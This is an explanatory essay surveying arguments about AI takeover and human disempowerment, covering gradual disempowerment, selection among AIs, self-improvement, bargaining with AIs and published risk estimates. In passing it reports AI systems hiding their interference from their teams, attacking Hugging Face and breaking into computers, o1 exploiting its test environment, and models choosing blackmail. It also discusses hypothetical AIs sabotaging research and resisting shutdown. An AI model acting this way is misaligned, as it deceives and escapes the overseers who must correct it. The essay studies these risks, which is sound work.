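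In the past, pay has usually risen alongside automation. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, even though machines took over many jobs in that time. New kinds of work appeared, such as digital marketing.

Economists disagree about whether AI has already made it harder for young people to find work in the jobs it can partly do, such as programming. The effect of AI is hard to separate from other causes because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back, just as ChatGPT appeared. Companies that cut back often stop hiring beginners first, so young programmers might have struggled even without AI. If AI is the main cause, their difficulties should grow as models improve, and young workers outside the technology industry should also struggle in jobs that AI can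 partly do.

Cost can also delay the effect of AI on jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision systems can already do. It estimated that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. People keep these jobs because the machines are still expensive, which keeps the wage ceiling high. Epoch estimates that prices are falling much faster than that, although for different tasks.

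Today's pay and employment figures cannot show what superintelligence would do to wages. Current AI does some tasks within a job and leaves the rest to people, and Korinek and Suh's model predicts that wages can rise under those conditions. In that model, business as usual can look much the same at first as a path on which wages collapse several years later. Figures on how many tasks only people can do, and how quickly that number is falling, would be more informative.

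## Could people lose their place without any AI seizing power?

People who lost their wages could still live well if governments shared out the income from the machines. But governments and companies might do less for people whose work they no longer needed. Some researchers fear that people would then gradually lose influence over their economy, government and culture, without any AI seizing power.

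The name for this, gradual disempowerment, comes from a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is a position paper, so it argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because they could not run without them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on.
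2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in each of these roles.
3. Institutions that go on relying on people lose out to those that use AI, so the pressure to serve people weakens.
4. As each system drifts, it becomes harder to use the others to correct it.

A company that can't find staff has to raise wages. A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated. If it were funded by taxes on a few AI companies instead, a new school would raise its revenue much less.

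A culture that harms its followers usually dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America that required celibacy, dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems could write a movement's songs, argue for it online and earn its money, it could prosper even if its followers fared badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that rejects much of the paper, accepts this point but argues that people would still be the audience, and would keep choosing what to watch and believe as long as they had money.

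The fourth step explains why the drift might be hard to reverse. Suppose voters want a law that reserves some jobs for people. Companies that have saved money by using AI can spend it on lobbying and on AI-written campaigns against the law. If the law fails, they save more money and can spend more on the next campaign.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while power stations and armies still needed people, those people could bargain.

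### When every machine does as its owner asks

The understanding objection does not help much here, because institutions can fail people without any machine misreading an instruction.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to be much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing crime itself. Suppose a police chief's promotion depends on the number of reported burglaries. An AI could lower that number by catching burglars or by making the reporting form so tedious that victims give up. If the chief mainly wants the promotion, an AI that understands him perfectly might choose to make the form tedious.

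Christiano thinks people would fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to follow, and people would need AI to repair them, but that AI would also pursue something measurable. His story assumes that developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people want, so it doesn't show that obedient AI would be dangerous. Obedient AI would be dangerous only if its owners' wishes conflicted.

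Suppose ten companies each earn 10 a year and employ people to review their AI's decisions. A company that stops the reviews saves 2. But each company that stops also makes society a little harder for people to steer, which costs each of the ten owners 0.5.

| Companies that stop the reviews | An owner who keeps them gets | An owner who stops them gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| One | 9.5 | 11.5 |
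| Nine | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| All ten | – | 7 |

An owner ends up 1.5 better off by stopping the reviews, whatever the others do. Ten loyal AIs that each consider only their own owner's choice will therefore all recommend stopping, and every owner will get 7 instead of 10. The owners would all prefer an agreement to keep the reviews, and a good AI would tell them so. The danger depends on whether the owners can make and enforce such an agreement.

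Andrew Critch told a longer story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies buy software that helps managers, and managers soon let it run their teams. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones in mining, construction and energy trade mainly with one another, and their last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that courts, which look for harm to consumers, find no grounds to act against the companies. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

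Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. The ending is the same each time because competition pushes every company in the same direction. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and she catches up. Correcting a single company or AI might have just as little effect on the outcome.

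But shareholders need oxygen too, so it is unclear why companies loyal to them would let it run out. Christiano has pressed Critch on this. Critch answers that each board would tell its AI chief executive to consult the board less often, because meetings slow the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would then fit the board's wishes less well. The board would tell it to go ahead anyway, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same.

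This is a plausible way for boards to lose control of their companies. It is a weaker explanation of extinction, because every board has more reason to reach an agreement as the air gets worse. Extinction would also require the boards to discover the danger too late or find that their AIs no longer obey them.

### How strong would the competition be?

Owners have to give up control only if keeping it would cost them a lot. Suppose two investment funds earn the same return, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year on people's welfare and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first fund has about 61% as much as the second. If both have grown, the first may still be far richer than when it started. It can stay in business unless the second fund can use its greater wealth to take the first fund's property.

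Competition among the AIs themselves could matter more. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that people will copy the systems that do best, much as natural selection spreads successful animals. He compares an AI told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and can also commit some profitable crimes, so it will tend to earn more. People also get used to AI that works well. Once a system has gone months without a mistake, a company may stop checking its decisions and give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

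Even a small advantage in copying themselves could soon make less scrupulous AIs half of all AIs if generations are short. Suppose they start as 10% of the total and leave 2% more copies in each generation than the others. They would reach half after about 111 generations, which is more than a century if a generation lasts a year, but just over two years if it lasts a week.

Hendrycks is right that AI could change much faster than living things do. The direction of the change depends on who chooses which systems to copy and what they can see of how those systems behave. Breeders made dogs gentler than wolves by breeding the gentle ones. Similarly, heavy fines or angry customers could make the law-abiding AI more profitable than the one that breaks the law. Developers have already pushed AI toward both worse and better behavior. OpenAI's training rewarded some agents that cheated, while Anthropic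 trained its later models to stop choosing blackmail in its test.

Hendrycks accepts that people can work against selection. He suggests giving AIs better motives, limiting what they may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. He thinks a single careful developer would not be enough, because less careful ones could outcompete it.

### Would loyal advisers warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders with truthful, superintelligent assistants would hear about the danger and stop it. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, so few people would need persuading. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep.

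In the example with ten companies, an owner who secretly stops the reviews gains 1.5 in the first year. If the other nine find out and stop theirs too, that owner gets 7 a year instead of 10 from then on. Breaking the agreement therefore makes sense only for an owner who cares little about the future or expects not to be found out. AI could help by checking whether everyone is keeping the agreement.

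This reply assumes that the advisers tell the truth about slow changes that nobody can easily check. The evidence from tests so far is mixed. Most models that interfered with an experiment told their team, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid it, and none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. These failures happened over hours or days, and nobody has tested whether an AI would give its owner unwelcome advice about the next twenty years.

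Leaders would also have to act on the advice. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, but emissions are still far too high to meet the governments' own targets. Governments did agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were available. Advanced AI also has few producers, but as with climate change, countries would give up a lot of money by holding back.

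Ordinary people might have worse AI advisers than the institutions they deal with. A tenant with one modest AI assistant would be in a weak position against a government running tens of thousands of better ones. Some people might also not want the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tests its own view by describing a world with about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that flatter them. In this scenario, people dismiss studies showing that their assistants play down the risks, and those who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. The essay calls this version of the argument more convincing than expected.

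A slow change would at least leave time to respond, which the essay gives as a reason to worry less about it than about a sudden takeover. Christiano is less confident. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then, he said, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want people to reverse the change, and together the AIs could prevent it.

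Companies were still a long way from that in late 2026. Anthropic said that Claude led a quarter of its AI research and that people still supervised that work. Whether people can reverse the change later depends on how much of that supervision remains as Claude's share grows.

### Property and votes

Even if no human could earn a wage, people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earned money too, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The heads of governments and AI companies would also keep their legal powers, so the essay expects power to become concentrated among a few people. It guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a future in which developers have learned to make AI do what people want but everyone loses power anyway.

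For most people, the difference might be small, since they would lose their influence in both cases. It matters more for survival, because a few powerful people would have their own reasons to keep the air breathable, even if they did nothing for anyone else's income.

The reply assumes that owners stay in control of what they own. English landowners before the Industrial Revolution owned most of the country's land and had the best political connections, but much of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings and queens kept their crowns but lost most of their power. An investor who cannot follow what her AI-run companies are doing would depend on an AI to tell her. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

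People without property would still have votes, which can be enough to protect people who do little paid work. Governments in rich democracies, for example, spend a great deal on pensioners. But votes count only if the people who run elections, courts and armies respect the result. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on protesters. A president with an obedient automated army would not face that risk, and the army's ability to interpret his wishes accurately would make the problem worse.

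Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that people who answer the argument tend to move the difficult part somewhere else. They might say that people will keep an income because the state will tax AI companies, and that the state will do this because voters will insist. The difficulty then moves to culture, which shapes voters' opinions and where AI may write most of what people read.

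His complaint is fair against anyone who relies on one institution to save the rest, but it doesn't show that all of them will weaken together. Institutions can also strengthen one another. For example, a free press can help voters remove a corrupt government, and people could use a strong state now to spread ownership of AI before wages fall.

### What oil states suggest

Some countries already get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A state that gets most of its income from oil gains little by educating its citizens. Economists have found that resource-rich countries often have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern they call the resource curse. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, 73.5% of people lived on less than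 $2.15 a day in 2024.

Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger than that of oil for two reasons. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy. And an oil state still needs people to work the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, while AI and robots could do all these jobs.

But oil states differ greatly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers build welfare states to stay in power when they face a credible threat of revolt.

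People in autocracies would be worse off if AI removed the threat of an uprising. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to let rulers detect and defeat almost any revolt. They put more hope in democracy, citing a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen.

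This is good evidence that sudden wealth doesn't have to corrupt a country whose institutions already work, and several countries with advanced AI companies are established democracies. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs its people as taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. It has not faced the situation Drago and Laine fear most, in which a government could do without nearly all of its people.

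They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share rich countries get from AI companies rose towards that level, voters would have a warning while governments still needed some of their work.

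## Would an AI with other goals have reason to leave people alone?

If taxes, laws and safety training all failed, people would have to rely on a powerful AI's own reasons for sparing them. An AI that did not share human values might still leave people alone because it found them interesting or thought the stronger machines needed for a takeover were too dangerous to build. It might also prefer trading to fighting, or give up almost nothing by sparing them.

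### Would it dare to build something stronger?

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the paperclip story into a mathematical model. It starts from an imaginary economy without trade, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call the jungle. Everyone there can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. If people's strengths range from 0 to 1, an AI with a strength above 1 will end up with everything, provided it always has a use for more.

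A new paperclip AI would start at strength 0 and would have to spend resources to get stronger. It chooses the strength y that leaves it with the most:

(what everyone weaker than y owns) − (the cost of reaching y)

Suppose people own 100 units of wealth, spread evenly across levels of strength from 0 to 1. If robbing everyone up to strength y costs the AI 40y² units, each step up brings in more than it costs, so the AI robs everyone and keeps 60 units after costs. If it costs 80y², the AI stops at 0.625. It takes 62.5 units from the weakest people, spends half of that doing so, and leaves the strongest alone because robbing them would cost more than it brought in.

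Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs that specialise. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI whose only goal is power. This specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a use for everything its maker owned, so it would take the paperclip AI's steel along with everyone else's, and nobody would make any paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would never switch it on. It would still build AIs to research better paperclips, because they could not take anything from it. Without the power to seize steel, it would have to buy it.

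Gans's argument relies on the premise that a weaker mind cannot control a stronger one, which the people who fear superintelligence most already accept. If the premise is true, it applies to machines as well as people.

One argument is that the existence of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't leave people worse off, because it would get everything by voluntary trade. But trade alone could push down wages, so this doesn't follow for people who live on them.

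### Could it trust a copy of itself?

Gans considers whether the AI could escape the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it took. He argues that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. If it switched itself off, it could not turn itself back on, and the AI might need it again, so it would stay on and keep gathering power with resources the AI wanted for paperclips.

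The AI might also improve itself without building anything separate. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this and keep its goal. If it could, the takeover in his model would go ahead after all.

Copying is the simplest way around his argument. If an AI wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, an exact copy wants the same thing, so the two have no reason to fight. Ten thousand copies could do a great deal that one could not, and copies of one model already worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. A goal like "more paperclips" would also be much easier to pass on than everything people care about, so an AI with a simple goal might solve its control problem long before people solved theirs.

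The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, finds Gans's assumptions debatable and tries to reach a similar conclusion without them. He argues that even a copy of an AI could be dangerous to the original. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, because rewarding it for every paperclip anyone makes would teach it very little. It may therefore come to value the paperclips it makes itself, and a copy with the same kind of goal would compete with it for steel.

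Retraining would not be safe either. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips has come to value bending metal into shape. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting paperclips in a mould is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for the first AI, which wanted bent metal. The first AI could not simply write its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that it may be no better at reading than people are.

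Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be less risky for an AI, but argues that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster might change its priorities. But an AI could instead rent computers or break into them, as the Hugging Face agents did.

### Would AI progress stop at human level?

In Salib's account, whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and making a successor that shares its goals. He expects it to see the danger first, since most people can follow the argument, while only a small number of researchers can improve AI. Nobody yet knows how to make a more capable system reliably share its maker's goals.

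If an AI could improve AI before it knew how to pass on its goals, it would stop at roughly human level until it learned how. People would then have a fair chance of learning to align AI before the AI did. If passing on goals turned out to be easier than improving AI, the AI could improve itself without risking its goals, so it would have no reason to wait. But people would probably have learned to align AI by then too.

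Salib predicted that AI progress would level off around human level, at least if the AIs could influence it. Progress has not leveled off so far, but this is a poor test of his prediction because people still decide what AI companies build. His argument is about systems that pursue their own goals, not tools that people use to improve AI.

Companies would have their own reasons to keep building better AIs. Salib suggests that AIs might stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. The AIs would have an extra motive, since companies stop running old models when they have better ones. This sabotage might prevent an intelligence explosion, but only by taking the decision away from people.

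*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This doesn't answer Salib, who agrees that being smarter would help if the goal stayed the same.

A better reply is that an AI might accept the risk of building a stronger one. In Gans's model, the paperclip AI is certain to lose everything if it does. But if the successor had a small chance of sharing its goal, and the AI stood to gain a trillion paperclips, an AI that valued every paperclip equally might build it anyway. An AI that expected its owners to replace it next month would have less to lose.

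An AI's fear of its own creations therefore gives people some protection if the AI still needs to become stronger before it can take over, but none if people have already made it strong enough.

### Would it find people interesting?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said its safety plan was to build an AI that was as curious as possible and sought the truth. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars.

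Scott Alexander replied that many scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely goes well for the flies. He also doubted that an AI's interest in people would last. Researchers have sometimes kept rats in ideal conditions to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to other experiments, many of them unpleasant for the rats.

Curiosity would give an AI some reason not to wipe people out. Extinction cannot be undone, so an AI that did not yet know what it would want to learn about people might preserve them, as botanists store seeds. But it would not need eight billion people for this, and a few thousand, or very detailed records, might be enough.

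An AI that was curious about people might also find them most interesting in circumstances they would hate. Historians write more about wars than about quiet decades. If an AI wanted to learn how people respond to famine, it would have a reason to cause one.

The plan also assumes that developers can choose what an AI wants. If they could reliably make it curious, they could presumably make it care about people instead, which would be safer.

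### When is bargaining better than fighting?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still avoid a fight that it could lose or that would destroy things it wanted. Salib and Goldstein (2026) study this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, strong enough to have some chance against people but not certain to win.

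By law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If it pursues its own goals, the company loses the work it could have been doing, so the company has a reason to retrain it or shut it down. Salib and Goldstein count this as an attack, because it would stop the AI from achieving what it wants. For an AI, an attack means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The researchers chose these payoffs to illustrate the problem:

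| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the highest combined payoff, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

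The exact numbers matter less than their order, which assumes that attacks cause losses, that the winner gains control of whatever is left, and that striking is better than waiting and defending. If defence were easier than attack, the two sides might be able to coexist despite their differences.

Salib and Goldstein think that promising AIs nobody will delete them would be an unreliable way to avoid conflict. Suppose people keep control of the AI but treat it better. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people will control it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, so 5,000 would be enough but 3,999 would not. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would have to give something up every year to keep it.

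They propose instead that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as it lets companies do. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as one that gives an AI computing time to use as it likes in return for a cancer drug. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and neither could make any more deals after destroying the other.

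If trade adds 300 a year to each side's payoff for ten years, peace is worth 6,000 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. An AI that trusted people to keep the peace would then keep it too. But an AI that expected people to attack would still be better off fighting. So trade can make peace worthwhile, but both sides also need reason to trust each other.

Property would also give AIs something to lose. An AI that expects its owners to shut it down has little reason to fear further punishment, but one with savings might obey the law to avoid a fine. But AIs could also use their wealth to gain power. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace would outweigh this risk. Their proposal would still let wealth pass from people to machines, which is the condition under which the economic route could lead to human extinction.

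### What happens as the gap widens?

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal would restrain every AI. A system strong enough to reliably overpower people might need nothing from them and risk nothing by attacking.

To see how bargaining power disappears, suppose an AI and people are dividing resources worth 100, and the winner of a fight would get everything. The AI will accept a deal only if it is worth at least as much as fighting, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus what the fight would cost it:

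| AI's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the AI | Least the AI would accept | Most people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 90% | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

A deal is still possible in the last row, because the AI would lose something even in a fight it is almost sure to win. But people can keep only as much as the AI would expect to lose by fighting.

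A deal made in the first row might not last either. An AI that later reached the last row could demand new terms, and people who expected this would have a reason to attack while they still had an even chance. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the Thucydides trap, named after the Greek historian who thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. They argue that trade reduces the danger because both sides gain from it. Trade helps only while people have something to offer.

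Because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at everything could gain by trading with them, and some people expect this to last longer than many think. But the AI might get more out of the land and energy people use than out of anything people could make with them.

### Is Earth too small to bother with?

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Earth catches the part that falls on its disc, which as a share of the whole is

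r² / 4d²

where r is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The result is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Earth therefore receives roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and almost all of the Sun's light misses it.

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and the AI could get all the energy it wanted elsewhere. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, but Arnault will not send you that money just because he can afford to.

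Yudkowsky imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that light could reach Earth, it would have slightly less energy for everything else. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to accept that loss, and without the gap Earth would freeze. Random generosity would not save people either. By comparison, the billionaire Bernard Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out of money, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

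He also doubts that people could buy their sunlight. Arnault would pay someone $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted that biscuit and had no cheaper way to get one. Comparative advantage doesn't show that trading is more profitable than taking what the other side lives on. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often gained more by taking it.

This is a strong answer to the claim that Earth is safe because the Sun is big, but it assumes that the AI wants practically all the sunlight.

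### Would some AIs be content with less?

An AI with a modest goal might stop expanding once it had a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call the project a failure and build another.

He expects training on difficult problems to make AI systems persistent, and cites OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model as an example. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a way to control the machine that ran the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

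The o1 example shows that a model can be very persistent at a task. It is weaker evidence that a model would seek unlimited resources, since the task was finished once it had the text. A company could want a system that works tirelessly to cure a disease but has no use for the rest of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. Gans's argument suggests a reason not to, which is that the servant might not stop. Because the lazy AI wants so little, it would gain little by taking that risk.

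If there were many superintelligences, though, the one that wanted the most resources would matter more than the average one. Even if ninety-nine left the sunlight alone, one that wanted all of it would still threaten Earth unless the others were willing and able to stop it.

### How much would sparing people cost?

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion covers only sunlight, and the real cost could be higher or lower.

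An AI could keep people alive on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of Earth's sunlight. Growing food wastes a lot of energy, but the total would still be small. People might then survive in enclosed farms and cities, with little other life left on Earth.

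Leaving the whole solar system as it is would require an AI to give up much more. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the energy in matter limits how much computing it can do. A sufficiently advanced AI might therefore want to take the Sun apart. It could still provide people with artificial light, but leaving the Sun intact would mean giving up most of what it wanted.

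Working around people could also delay an AI's plans, because its first mines and factories would be on Earth. A one-year delay would be one part in five billion of the time available to an AI that expected to use the Sun for five billion years, but 1% for an AI that cared only about the next century. An AI racing against a rival might think even a month was too long. People would therefore be in most danger while the AI was still building its first factories and had only Earth's resources.

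### Would a little kindness be enough?

Yudkowsky's argument is explicitly about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A very small amount of concern would change the calculation. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away one part in 2.2 billion of it would give one cent every 440 years. Many people who think of themselves as selfish do far more than that for strangers.

Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about people to this slight degree. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asks defenders of the sunlight argument to answer him, and notes that the researcher Carl Shulman agrees with Christiano almost entirely.

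The size of the Sun matters in this version of the argument. An AI with only slight concern for people might spare them if it had the whole Sun available. It probably wouldn't if it had only Earth's resources, because sparing people might then mean giving up a large part of what it could have.

It is also easier to see how an AI could end up with slight concern for people than with full agreement with human values. Training on human writing and on helpfulness might leave an AI with a little concern for people even if it fails to make the AI put them first. Having no concern for people at all would be almost as specific an outcome as having exactly the right amount.

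But an AI could have many slight concerns, and some might conflict with sparing people. If it cared a little about people but slightly more about having no gaps in its solar collectors, it would not spare the people. Aversion to risk could also easily outweigh its kindness if it thought people might someday cause trouble.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would take the form people want. An AI trained to please might care about something close to people's welfare, such as expressions of gratitude. It could then satisfy that concern with the fewest resources by making a simplified, always grateful copy of a person. An AI that wanted people to exist might store them as frozen embryos or keep a small group in a closed habitat.

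The way humans treat animals gives some support to both sides. Most people care about chimpanzees at least slightly, and some give money to protect them. Wild chimpanzees still exist, but they are endangered because people hunt them and clear their forests. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant others protections that require much sacrifice. Many shoppers dislike cruelty to animals but will pay only a little more to prevent it.

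Christiano could reply that people must give up a noticeable share of their land to spare chimpanzees, while a superintelligence would give up practically nothing to spare Earth. That difference is real, but people who have more money than they can spend don't always use the surplus to help animals. Slight concern therefore doesn't always lead to help, even when helping requires little sacrifice.

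### Staying alive and staying in charge

An AI that had already taken control might keep people alive out of curiosity or slight concern for them, but it could study them or make them comfortable without letting them govern themselves.

An AI with other goals would also have a reason to keep control, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, perhaps with a conflicting goal. If leaving people free were perfectly safe, an AI that put its chance of losing a fight with them at one in a billion would still do better to give up Earth's sunlight than to fight. But since free people could build a rival, it might let them live while taking away their chip factories and watching what they did. This would take few of its resources and remove most of the danger to it.

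An AI might hold back from taking over if it feared its own creations or a damaging war, so these fears could protect people's control as well as their lives. They matter most while people can still resist the AI. People could strengthen the fear of war by keeping the ability to switch AI systems off and by running essential services without them. If an AI became strong enough to ignore both fears, people's survival would depend on whether it cared about them at all. To leave them in charge as well, it would have to care about letting them make their own decisions, including ones that might put its plans at risk.

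## How likely do people think it is, and where do their estimates part?

Estimates of the danger range from well under 1% to more than 90%, partly because people disagree about the premises and partly because they are estimating different events over different periods.

### Multiplying the premises

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

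| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
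| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He put the result at about 5%, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

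His two 40% estimates are for the points where he thought people had the best chance of avoiding disaster. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before deployment. He also thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was so far short of the loss of all human power that people would have room to correct the problem.

Part of Carlsmith's 5% reflects doubt about whether anyone would build such systems by 2070. Someone who was certain of the first two premises and kept his other figures would get about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

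### Do long arguments push the answer down?

Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation as a "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any claim nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. Someone who gives every step 80% will get 26% for an argument with six steps and 11% for one with ten, even if the longer version only describes the same events in more detail.

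People estimating the later premises may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage that people failed to prevent. A further failure is more likely in that world than it seems today.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

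The forecaster Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong, when he could have listed what has to go right for people to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If four things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41%, so the risk is 59%. People who are reluctant to call any step nearly certain will therefore get a higher risk estimate from this framing than from Carlsmith's.

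Carlsmith accepts that there is a problem with breaking claims into parts, but in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he replied that people shouldn't stop doing it, because estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to be true.

### Does a confident story push it up?

The story "a company builds a superintelligence, the AI hides its real goals, and it kills everyone" contains at least three uncertain claims. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 51% chance.

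Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thinks long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts should leave people less certain. He also suspects that people discover and pass on more arguments for fearing AI than against it, because someone who finds a new reason for fear may spend years developing it, while someone who finds the fear unconvincing usually moves on. He still considers the risk important.

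Carlsmith had similar doubts about his own work. He had discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. His six premises also describe what he called "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such detailed visions are usually wrong.

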